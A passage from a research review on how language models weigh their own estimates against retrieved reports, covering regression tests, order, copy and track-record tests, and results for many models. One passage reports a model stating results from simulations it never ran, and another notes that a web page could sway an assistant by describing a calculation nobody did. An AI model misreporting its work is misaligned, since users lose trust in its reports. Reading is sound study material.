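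Both measures need a stated probability. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) notes that a person or model chooses correctly whenever its probability is on the same side of one half as the Bayesian probability. A model that should state 0.875 makes the same choice at 0.51 or 0.99, so a test that records only choices would miss either error.

### The regression test

A single case cannot show why the model overshot. It may have treated the report as having a ratio of 3.86, or it may have used the correct ratio but multiplied its own log-odds by 1.30. Both errors move an estimate of 0.70 to 0.90, but they give different results from other starting estimates.

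| Own estimate | Correct answer | If the model overweights the report | If the model overweights its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.563 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.794 | 0.750 |
| 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

A regression across many claims separates these explanations. When sources report probabilities, the researcher fits

final log-odds = intercept + b × own log-odds + c × reported log-odds,

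where b is the prior slope. Each rule predicts a different pattern.

| Rule | b (own estimate) | c (report) | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the page | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the page's figure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithmic pool | w | 1 − w | 0 |
| Multiplicative pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative pool with base-rate correction | 1 | 1 | Minus the base rate's log-odds |
| Bayes' rule for one kind of flat assertion | 1 | Not applicable | Log of the likelihood ratio |
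| Linear pool | Not constant | Not constant | Not constant |

The linear pool is linear only on the probability scale, where its coefficients are w and 1 − w. On the log-odds scale, it flattens at the extremes. For example, with equal weights and a retrieved page at 0.50, raising the assistant's estimate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds of that estimate but only 0.02 to the pooled log-odds. A logarithmic pool would add 1.16 to the pooled log-odds.

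The claims need to include some extreme estimates, because the linear and logarithmic pools give almost identical results for estimates of 0.70 and 0.80. With an own estimate of 0.02 and a retrieved page's estimate of 0.70, the equal-weight linear pool gives 0.36, the logarithmic pool 0.18 and the multiplicative pool 0.05.

Leaving b and c free in the regression also matters. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) models tool use as a logarithmic pool of the LLM's belief before the tool and a tool-conditioned belief, with one number for the tool's authority. This is a reasonable way to model deference, but someone who fits only that number cannot discover that an assistant adds up evidence. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, likewise recommend regression over ratio formulas such as the weight of advice.

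Shao and colleagues extend the method to related reports by adding a term for sources whose three reports all agree. The term's coefficient shows how many independent reports would influence the model as much as one such source.

Noise in the model's own estimate makes the prior slope look too low. Suppose the model's own log-odds vary across claims with variance 1, and each reading adds noise with variance 0.25. A perfect Bayesian would then appear to have a slope of 1/1.25, or 0.80. Averaging five readings would raise this to 0.95.

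Using the same readings to choose claims and to analyze them adds another bias, because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a higher one. Kawada and Kellis avoid this by splitting the 48 unaided answers to each problem in half. They use one half to select problems and the other to measure how well the model does on them.

### Tests that need no correct answer

Some tests check whether the assistant makes changes that no consistent agent would make, or fails to make changes that a consistent agent should. They work even when nobody knows the correct probability.

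#### Changing the order

If two reports are conditionally independent, reading them in a different order should not change the final estimate. Kawada and Kellis derive what happens to a model that shrinks its current log-odds each time it reads something. With a prior slope of s, and reports worth x and then y in log-odds, its final log-odds are

s² × own log-odds + s × x + y.

Suppose an assistant at 0.70 reads one affirmation and one denial, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. The reports cancel out, so a Bayesian ends at 0.70. An assistant with a slope of 0.5 ends at 0.38 if the denial comes last and at 0.71 if the affirmation comes last. Because 0.71 is so close to the Bayesian answer, a test that uses only one order could miss the problem.

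The order of events is sometimes evidence, since a later inspection of a bridge may replace an earlier one. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, therefore vary the time of an event separately from the position of its report in the text. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) shuffles the evidence from the first four rounds of an interaction and checks whether the model still agrees with a Bayesian assistant. This comparison is useful because a model that ignores all the evidence also passes a test of order alone.

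#### Duplicating a report

A copy of an earlier report should not change a model's estimate. But a model might discount a second report only because it comes from the same author or looks repetitive, so the test needs a control. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* compares a copied report with one that has the same author and outcome but is presented as a new measurement. It also includes a report with the opposite outcome.

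For an assistant at 0.70 and the source that was right seven times out of eight, the correct answers are as follows.

| What the assistant reads | Joint likelihood ratio | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One affirmation | 4 | 0.903 |
| The affirmation and a copy of it | 4 | 0.903 |
| The affirmation and a new measurement that agrees | 12 | 0.966 |
| The affirmation and a new measurement that disagrees | 1 | 0.700 |

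The two agreeing measurements have a joint ratio of 12 instead of 16 because both depend on the source's reliability, which is uncertain. A model that stays at 0.903 in both the second and third rows gives no weight to repetition, so it has not distinguished the copy from a second measurement.

Researchers should create the copies themselves if they can, because sorting existing news articles by similarity would mix copies with independent reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) finds that text-embedding models, which score how similar two texts are in meaning, rate independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report.

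#### Exchanging track records

In a history-swap test, two sources disagree and the researcher exchanges their track records, leaving everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues use records of seven out of eight and four out of eight. By the formula above, the better source has a ratio of 4 and the other a ratio of 1. If nothing else favours either answer, the better source's answer has a probability of 0.80. Exchanging the records should lower that to 0.20, so an agent that must choose one answer should switch every time.

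Zhang and colleagues also ask each model, in a separate context, which source has the better record. The answer helps distinguish a model that overlooks the records from one that reads them but doesn't use them. Both questions are needed because models that identified the better source almost every time ranged from never switching to always switching.

The order of items can distort a test that swaps their source labels. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) controls for this by showing each pair of items four times, with the original and swapped labels, each in both orders. Each item appears once with each label in each position, so a preference for whichever item comes first cancels out.

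#### Predicting the update

A Bayesian's estimate should not drift in a predictable direction. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measure such drift by regressing the change in probability on the initial probability. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which they call belief entrenchment.

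The test needs no answer key, but a zero slope is the right standard only if the initial estimates are calibrated. Suppose a model starts at 0.90 on claims that are true 70% of the time, and at 0.10 on claims that are true 30% of the time. It then reads one report on each claim from a source that is right 80% of the time, and updates by Bayes' rule. Its average estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.866 on the first group and rises from 0.10 to 0.134 on the second, so the slope of the change against the initial estimate is −0.08. This correction for overconfidence could hide real entrenchment. Noise in the initial estimate also lowers the slope, so a positive slope is more informative than a slope of zero.

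The slope also depends on which reports the researcher selects. If the researcher shows the model only reports that contradict it, even a perfect Bayesian will have a negative slope.

### Comparing a model with its own likelihoods

Bayes' rule also connects a model's update to the probability it assigns to the evidence under each answer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) measures this connection with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

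In one of their examples, the possible answers are a speaker's favourite author, such as Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". Separate instances of the model supply three kinds of probability:

- The prior is the probability of each author's name after a short conversation history.
- The likelihood is the probability of the evidence phrase after a text that names the author.
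- The posterior is the probability of each name after the history and the evidence.

The expected update is the natural log of the likelihood ratio between two authors. If a phrase is three times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, seeing it should raise the log-odds of Austen against Shakespeare by 1.10. The observed update is the actual change in the log-odds. The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates.

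Imran and colleagues calculated it from 6,460 comparisons in ten categories for models from five families. It was positive for every model and generally rose with size, from 0.477 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

A model can have a high coefficient even if its updates are the wrong size. One that always moved exactly half as far as its likelihoods implied would have a coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the gradient of observed on expected updates, which should be 1. The gradient was below 1 in every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten for which they list figures. They are unsure why, but it was lower when the evidence phrase was less probable.

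They rejected a measure based on the average squared error because it rewards uninformative models. A model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, and so a perfect score. Their results cover only models without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also use the probability of a phrase as a stand-in for belief, although that probability depends partly on wording.

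*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) similarly compares the posteriors that models state in words with those implied by the priors and likelihoods they state.

### Choosing a standard of reference

Artificial worlds give the most precise standard for measuring departures. Shao and colleagues tell the model the starting probability, the sources' reliability and how the reports depend on each other, so a short program can calculate the correct answer for all 64 patterns of six yes/no reports. Testing four commercial models took 57,600 requests and cost $99.45. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses invented protein classes and experiments with made-up names, so the model can't have learned about them in training. When the model chooses which experiments to run, a Bayesian program updates on the same results, so readers can distinguish bad updating from bad choices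 of experiment.

However, a prompt full of stated probabilities can become a test of arithmetic. A model that calculates well might still misjudge a real web page, where nobody states how reliable the source is.

Self-elicited likelihoods work for real pages, but they test consistency instead of accuracy. A model passes the test if it considers a joke forum 99% reliable and updates accordingly. The likelihoods can also be poorly measured. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for the log of a likelihood ratio produced inflated values that often had the wrong sign. It worked better to have the model rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The method adds 0.5 to each rating and divides the first by the second, so ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 3.4. These ratings are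 only substitutes for probabilities, and the paper allows for scaling down their combined effect.

Self-elicited probabilities may contradict each other. If a model assigns 0.70 to a claim in one conversation and 0.40 to its negation in another, there is no single prior from which to calculate the correct update. *From Prompts to Posteriors* checks for such contradictions across separate conversations and within one conversation, where consistency is easier.

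Only real outcomes show whether an assistant's answers are accurate in use, but they are noisy. If the correct answer is 0.875 and the model gives 0.90, detecting the excess Brier score of 0.0006 at two standard errors would take about 2,800 such claims, even for a researcher who knew the correct probability. In an artificial world, one answer is enough to see the same error, apart from the model's own variation.

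Outcomes are better suited to comparing two versions of an assistant on the same claims. Shao and colleagues point out that the difference between the Brier scores with and without an instruction estimates how much the instruction helps, even when the correct probabilities are unknown.

### When a low weight on one's own estimate is correct

Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 0.70, reads a page that puts the probability at 0.80, and answers 0.80. It has apparently given its own estimate no weight. This is correct if the 0.70 came only from the same page or a shared base rate, but not if the model had separate evidence. The three numbers are the same either way, so a regression on them can't show whether the model was right to defer.

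A low weight can also correct for overconfidence. If a model's stated log-odds are twice as extreme as its evidence justifies, the most accurate prior slope is 0.5. Kawada and Kellis use a benchmark of one, which applies to an agent that believes its stated estimate. A slope below one shows that the model did not treat its estimate as a Bayesian prior, but it may make the model's final answers more accurate.

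The source's reliability can distort the slope in the other direction. If pages are more reliable on the well-documented claims that the model already knows, a Bayesian updates more on those claims, and its slope can exceed one. The researcher has to hold reliability constant or include it in the regression.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that fitted weights show how much people trust their advisers, in the sense of how precise they think each one is, only if people combine forecasts by the assumed linear rule. If people sometimes average the forecasts and sometimes pick one adviser's, the weights describe their average behaviour but not how precise they think each adviser is.

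Artificial facts remove most of the ambiguity, because the researcher decides what evidence each party has. For real claims, the researcher can fit a second regression that predicts whether each claim is true from the model's own log-odds and the reported log-odds. Its coefficients show how much weight each deserved on those claims. For example, a model might give its own log-odds a weight of 0.4 and the reported log-odds a weight of 0.7. If the second regression gives the same coefficients, the model is using its sources well, despite its low prior slope. If it gives 0.9 and 0.7, the model is discarding useful knowledge. The result may change with a different mix of claims and pages.

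### Wording, decoding and elicitation

Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's answer in ways that look like effects of evidence. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares targeted changes to a prompt with paraphrases that should make no difference. Of 14 results that were significant when judged against the model's normal variation between runs, 12 were not significant when judged against paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so paraphrasing may not explain all of the difference. Li and colleagues guard against this problem by presenting each source's figure in four wordings.

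Even irrelevant text can have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues added text that contained no evidence but matched the length of the evidence summaries they were testing, the effect of presentation order in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points. Without this control, they might have credited the whole improvement to the summaries.

Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's token probabilities into text, can exaggerate or hide an update. If the model always writes its most probable answer, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the answer, while a change from 0.51 to 0.99 leaves it the same. Kawada and Kellis therefore measure the prior slope directly from the probabilities. They also fit a regression to whether models adopt a suggestion, but its coefficient depends on the amount of other variation. The coefficient can rank models, but a value of one has no special meaning.

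The form of the question also affects the measurement. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) asked models either for one probability or for five possible estimates with weights, which it then averaged. Asking for five reduced the average movement in the expected direction by 7.9, 13.7 and 2.5 percentage points in three model configurations. It also produced fewer answers at or below 5% and at or above 95%. A researcher who used only one format could mistake its effect for caution or overreaction by the model.

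Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers usually replace them with a value just inside the range. An answer of 100% has log-odds of 6.9 if answers are capped at 99.9%, but 13.8 if the cap is 99.9999%, so a few such answers can dominate a regression. Shao and colleagues use a cap of 99.9% and repeat their main analysis with 99.9999%.

Asking a model how much it trusts a source does not replace these measurements. When Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 predictions from sources with similarly high error rates, it gave predictions labelled as human about 1.5 percentage points less weight than predictions from unidentified sources, but its stated trust in the two kinds of source did not differ significantly.

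## How models weigh their own estimate against a claim

In most early tests of knowledge conflicts, researchers showed a model a passage that contradicted its training and counted how often it changed its answer. Xu and colleagues surveyed this work in 2024. According to Kawada and Kellis, other studies from 2023 and 2024 showed that a model is more or less likely to accept a passage depending on the strength of its prior and on cues about the source. But a count of changed answers can't show whether the model gave its prior and the passage the right weights. Several experiments in 2026 came closer to measuring those weights.

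### The weight on the model's own estimate

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The problems covered arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. They measured the probability a model assigned to a candidate answer before any source mentioned it, then measured the probabilities again after a tool or a user proposed that answer.

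The nine models given the full arithmetic test had prior slopes between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas a Bayesian's slope is 1. Across 51 further combinations of model and subject, slopes ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

Suppose an assistant with such a slope reads a report from a source that is right 80% of the time, and gives the report its correct likelihood ratio.

| Own estimate | Report | Slope of 1 (Bayes' rule) | Slope of 0.65 | Slope of 0.20 |
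|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Affirms | 0.903 | 0.874 | 0.826 |
| 0.70 | Denies | 0.368 | 0.302 | 0.228 |
| 0.99 | Denies | 0.961 | 0.832 | 0.385 |

A low slope matters most in the last row, where one denial from a fallible source overturns a belief the assistant held with near certainty. It matters little when the source agrees with a moderately confident assistant.

The slope also depended on the source of the proposed answer, and was lower for a tool's output than for a user's statement in all nine models. The last column shows how often each model accepted its own most common wrong answer when a source proposed it.

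| Model | Slope, user's statement | Slope, tool's output | Accepts its own favourite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 97% |

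Gemma-4-E4B's slope of zero means that, once a tool had proposed an answer, the model's earlier view of that answer made no difference.

The models also gave the reports a great deal of weight. After allowing for the low slopes, Kawada and Kellis estimate that a report added between 7 and 36 to the log-odds of the proposed answer. Adding 7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1,100, which is reasonable for a source that is right 80% of the time if its errors are spread evenly over about 275 wrong numbers. Adding 36 corresponds to a ratio of about four quadrillion, which no real calculator or user is reliable enough to justify. Some models gave the reports so much weight that they would have deferred to the source even with a slope of one.

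All nine models also accepted fewer wrong answers when a user wrote "I believe the answer is" than when the user said the same number came from a calculator. The median gap was 17.6 percentage points. Naming a different tool made little difference. A web page could therefore gain influence over an assistant by describing a calculation that nobody carried out.

### Errors that the model already favoured

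The models were especially likely to accept wrong answers that they often gave unaided. Kawada and Kellis compared each model's most common wrong answer to a problem with other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time and the others 6% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time and the others 63% to 66% of the time.

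A Bayesian also finds a report more convincing if it already considered the answer likely, so this preference is not in itself a mistake. The Bayesian's preference is stronger, with a slope of one, than the preference in these models. The effect of their low slopes is visible when they accept answers they had considered unlikely, as the Llama models did about two thirds of the time.

Favourite errors are still a practical danger. Depending on the model, the favourite error already had more probability than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of the problems where the two could be compared, so a source that proposed it reinforced a mistake the model was about to make. An assistant runs this risk when it consults a second model with similar training, because the two are likely to share favourite errors. Tests that replace a tool's correct output with a random wrong number would not detect this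 risk.

### When a slope below one is reasonable

A logarithmic pool also prescribes a slope below one, which means the model discounts its own estimate. This suits two parties who have interpreted the same evidence differently. But a calculator works out 4 × 28 + 15 without using the model's guess, so its output is new evidence, and a well-calibrated model should keep full weight on its own estimate when combining the two. Discounting makes more sense when the claim comes from a web page that the model may have read in training.

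The measurements are evidence against one alternative, that the models were averaging probabilities. If a model averaged its own estimate with a source it treated as certain, its slope would be close to zero for answers it had thought very unlikely and steeper for more likely ones. Kawada and Kellis instead found a nearly straight line on the log scale.

A low slope could also correct for overconfidence, and the arithmetic models were badly overconfident on some problems. Where a model tended to make one particular mistake, that mistake was a median of 18 to 15,000 times as probable as the correct answer, depending on the model. Discounting the initial estimate would have helped on these problems, but they were chosen for that tendency.

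Two other findings make it hard to explain the low slopes as a sensible correction for overconfidence. One is that the slope differs between tools and users. The model's own estimate is equally overconfident whoever proposes the answer, so the correction should be the same. A more reliable source should have a higher likelihood ratio but the same slope. Gemma-4-E4B's slopes of 0.60 and 0.00 can't both be the right correction.

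Shared mistakes probably don't explain why the models had a higher slope for users than for calculators. A Bayesian might have a lower slope for a source that it expected to share more of its own mistakes, because an answer it already favoured would be weaker evidence coming from that source. A language model presumably shares more mistakes with people than with calculators, so this would lower the slope for users.

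The other finding, from trials with two different messages, is that the models discounted whatever they currently believed each time a new message arrived. A correction for overconfidence should happen only once. The first message lost between 39% and 71% of its effect when a second followed, and later messages counted for more. If a model with a slope of 0.65 kept discounting in this way, five successive reports would reduce the weight of its own log-odds to 12% of the original. An assistant that reads pages one after another could lose a good initial estimate even if no single page had much influence.

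### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models use what they can check. In the logical-constraint problems, the model has to find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one, since the model only has to test it against each condition.

When checking solutions with room to write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones, and the other, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected 73%. In separate trials, a user or tool proposed the same solutions while the model was solving the problem. The models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected when checking. Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, adopted all of them.

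The two tasks took place in separate conversations, so no model saw its own rejection and then ignored it. The checking results may also overstate the models' ability, because the researchers didn't test the version with written working on valid solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In a different test, which asked about individual conditions, most models could still tell satisfied conditions from unsatisfied ones, with balanced accuracies between 67% and 100% in eleven models.

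The pattern was weaker but still common in physics and molecular biology. In the 18 combinations of model and task where checking was informative, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of those combinations. A correct rejection made a measurable difference only in the easiest checking task, comparing two strands of DNA position by position.

Room to reason seems to help a model resist wrong answers if the model uses it. On the science problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working out of a possible 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply at once, 45% when it did a little working and 21% when it did the most. It may have worked longest on problems it could solve anyway, so the last two figures don't prove that the extra working caused the improvement.

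Experiments on models' internal activations suggest that a model can hold information that doesn't affect its answer. A simple classifier could detect from these activations whether a proposed sum or product had the right last digit, which is easy to check. It scored 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 for Gemma-4-E4B, where guessing would score about 0.47. Strengthening this signal in Gemma raised the share of proposed answers it accepted from 37% to 53%. Doing the same in Llama had almost no effect, even though the signal was easier to detect there.

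All these problems had exact answers and came from artificial tests, and the twelve models were open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters. The figures therefore don't show how the strongest commercial assistants treat ordinary web pages.

### Recognising the better source without relying on it

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, including commercial ones, and found a similar gap between knowledge and use of a source's track record. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about, for example, where an object is or who has permission to do something. The answers aren't in the models' training data, so a model's choice depends on how it weighs the sources.

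The history-swap test exchanged the track records of two sources, one right seven times out of eight and the other four. These results cover the eight models that almost always identified the better source and come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
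| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

A model that always picks the likelier answer should change by 100 points. One that picks each answer as often as its probability would change by 60 points, because the better source's answer has a probability of 0.80. Grok 4.3's change of 73 points is therefore compatible with reasonable weights. Changes close to zero are not, because only the records favoured one source over the other.

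Failure to read the records doesn't explain the small changes. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of only 0.7 points even in scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both before and after the swap. Its reading was still rather shallow, since it recalled both exact scores only 54.5% of the time and never identified equal records as equal.

Irrelevant features sometimes mattered more than reliability. Changing the order in which the reports appeared shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, and changing the time of the reported events shifted them by 52.3. For GPT-6 Sol, order shifted choices by only 0.2 points, while event time shifted them by 99.8. When a trusted record settled the question, most of the models chose correctly at least 96% of the time, so the large differences appeared only when the models had to weigh conflicting evidence.

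#### Restating the evidence

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get three Qwen models to use the track records without giving them new evidence. They tested four versions of the prompt. The first added irrelevant text of similar length, the second restated the relevant facts in prose, and the third arranged those facts in a ledger by source. The fourth kept the ledger and added a general rule for weighing evidence. The table shows how much the models' choices changed, in percentage points, after a history swap.

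| Prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| With irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| With a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| With a ledger and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, and the comparison with irrelevant text shows that this was not because the prompt was longer. Organising them as a ledger made no reliable further difference. The rule had the largest effect, which suggests that these models could use a track record but did not do so by default.

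The same changes did not work for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A swap changed its choices by less than one point under every prompt, and restating the facts made it more sensitive to the order of the text. A designer who adds a weighting rule to an assistant's instructions therefore has to test it on the model the assistant runs on. All the interventions also used explicit records such as "seven of eight", which few web pages supply.

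### Near-exact updates when the likelihoods are known

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports much more favourable results. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested models on two tasks in which evidence arrives step by step. In the first, the model had to classify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt stated the prior probability of each of eight classes and the exact probabilities that governed the results. The second was a game of 20 Questions about animals, in which the likelihoods came from the model's own judgements.

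Without reasoning, none of the five open models updated accurately on either task. By the end, they gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than did a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments or questions. The newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

Three of the models had a reasoning mode, which nearly eliminated the error on the protein task. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Reasoning also helped in 20 Questions, where Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

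In a harder version of the protein task, no simple formula gives the likelihoods, so a program has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the need for simulation without prompting. When it could not run code, it either reported results from simulations it had never run or used approximations that were too crude. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

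These results are compatible with the low slopes that Kawada and Kellis measured, because the tasks differ. In the protein task, the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods, so the model only has to calculate. In the arithmetic trials, the model used its own prior and was not told how reliable the source was, and the researchers read the probabilities from its immediate answer. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios fall in between, since they give each source's record but leave the model to decide what that record implies.

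A web page comes with even less information about its reliability. If a prompt states that the local history site affirms 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a reasoning model should easily update its estimate from 0.70 to the correct answer of 0.875. If the prompt doesn't give those rates, the model has to estimate them itself.

| Assumed share of false claims that the site affirms | Likelihood ratio | Probability after Bayes' rule |
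|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.955 |
| 30% (correct) | 3 | 0.875 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.778 |

All three calculations are correct. The errors in the first and last rows come entirely from misjudging the site, so more careful arithmetic or a Python interpreter wouldn't remove them. The 20 Questions task doesn't test that judgment either, because it only checks whether the model is consistent with its own likelihoods.

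A model's prior can also change between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events and looked for contradictions, such as a set of exclusive outcomes whose probabilities don't sum to one. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, contradictions appeared in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of contradiction. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. An assistant that gets its own estimate in a fresh conversation, so that the retrieved page doesn't influence it, should therefore state that estimate in the conversation where it does the update.

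### Evidence that erases a strong prior

Filbry and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may no longer need systems that force them to update by a fixed outside procedure. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion for an older model. The system it describes proposes scientific hypotheses, tests them on data and looks for results that change a language model's beliefs, so it needs sensible estimates before and after each test.

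In a diagnostic added in February 2026, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The researchers then showed it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it. Its probability fell to 0.51, as if it had counted the facts and ignored its earlier estimate. The system's explicit update, which combines the model's answers from before and after it saw the evidence, gave 0.74.

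Agarwal and colleagues describe the second figure as a Bayesian update, but it is in effect an equal-weight average of 0.96 and 0.51. If the fifty facts were balanced, with a joint likelihood ratio of 1, Bayes' rule would leave the estimate at 0.96. Measured against 0.96, the excess Brier score is 0.203 for the model's own answer and 0.048 for the explicit update, so averaging removed most of the error but not all of it.

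The facts may not have been balanced evidence. If 90% of the facts about a true hypothesis would support it, compared with half for a false one, an even split would be overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis. To judge this, the model would have to know how the researchers chose the facts. The diagnostic also covers only one hypothesis and one model, which newer reasoning models have long since surpassed. It is a striking example of a slope near zero but can't show how common such cases are.

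Retrieved evidence can also bring a model's starting estimate closer to the one it gives after seeing new test results. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini up to 25 related earlier findings before it judged a new hypothesis. This reduced the number of surprising results by about 37%, though some results became surprising only because the earlier findings had shifted the estimate in the wrong direction. The comparison used the model's own later belief as the standard, so it doesn't show that either estimate was accurate.

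### Training models on Bayesian examples

Another approach is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of correct updating. Filbry and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues' *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026) as an example of fine-tuning that makes models follow Bayes' rule when evidence arrives in sequence. This method aims to change how the model itself responds to evidence, whereas an outside rule corrects the answers of a model that still updates badly.

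Such training needs examples with known correct answers, which are easiest to produce when the designer sets the priors and likelihoods. A model trained on these examples can therefore learn to combine numbers properly without learning how reliable a local history site is. To learn to estimate reliability as well, it would need examples from real sources whose claims have been checked.

Training a model towards a slope of one could do harm if its own estimates remain overconfident. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to claims that are true 90% of the time, and a source that is right 80% of the time denies one of them. Applying Bayes' rule to the 0.99 gives 0.961, but the correct probability is 0.692. A model with a slope of 0.5 would give 0.713, which is much closer to the correct value. The designer should correct the model's initial estimates before training it to give them full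 weight.

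## How models count copied and related reports

Most early tests of how models count agreeing reports used exact repeats, which should add no weight. In late 2026 researchers also tested related reports, such as two articles based on the same interview. In some tests they told the models how the reports were related, and in others the models had to infer it.

### An artificial world with exact answers

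In Shao and colleagues' artificial world, each case has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and a stated prior probability of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 that the state is 1. Two sources each have their own reading of the state. Each source then issues three reports, each of which repeats its reading or, with a fixed probability, reverses it.

Each report on its own is right 65% of the time. The researchers vary how often the readings are wrong and how often the reports reverse them. This changes how strongly reports from one source depend on each other, measured by the correlation between two of them being right. The last column below applies the result to an assistant that initially gives the claim a probability of 0.70 and then reads three reports from one source, all affirming it.

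| Dependence | Source's reading is right | Report reverses the reading | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Correct answer from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 0.937 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 0.870 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 0.837 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 0.813 |

The figure of 1.702 comes from comparing likelihoods.

1. If the claim is true, all three reports affirm it with probability 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387. The first term covers a correct reading that every report repeats, and the second a wrong reading that every report reverses.
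2. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.87. One report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, and 1.86 raised to the power 1.702 is 2.87.

At this level of dependence, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth. If two of a source's reports affirm a claim and one denies it, the denial cancels one affirmation and the source counts as exactly one report. Dependence therefore matters only when all of a source's reports agree.

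The prompt discloses all these settings. Four commercial models answered 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence.

### How much weight the models gave

Without advice on how to count reports, the models gave three agreeing reports from one source the following weights, where one independent report has a weight of 1.

| Dependence | Correct | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
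|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.997 | 3.000 | 3.908 | 0.788 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.700 | 1.702 | 2.640 | 0.672 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.274 | 1.275 | 2.177 | 0.782 |
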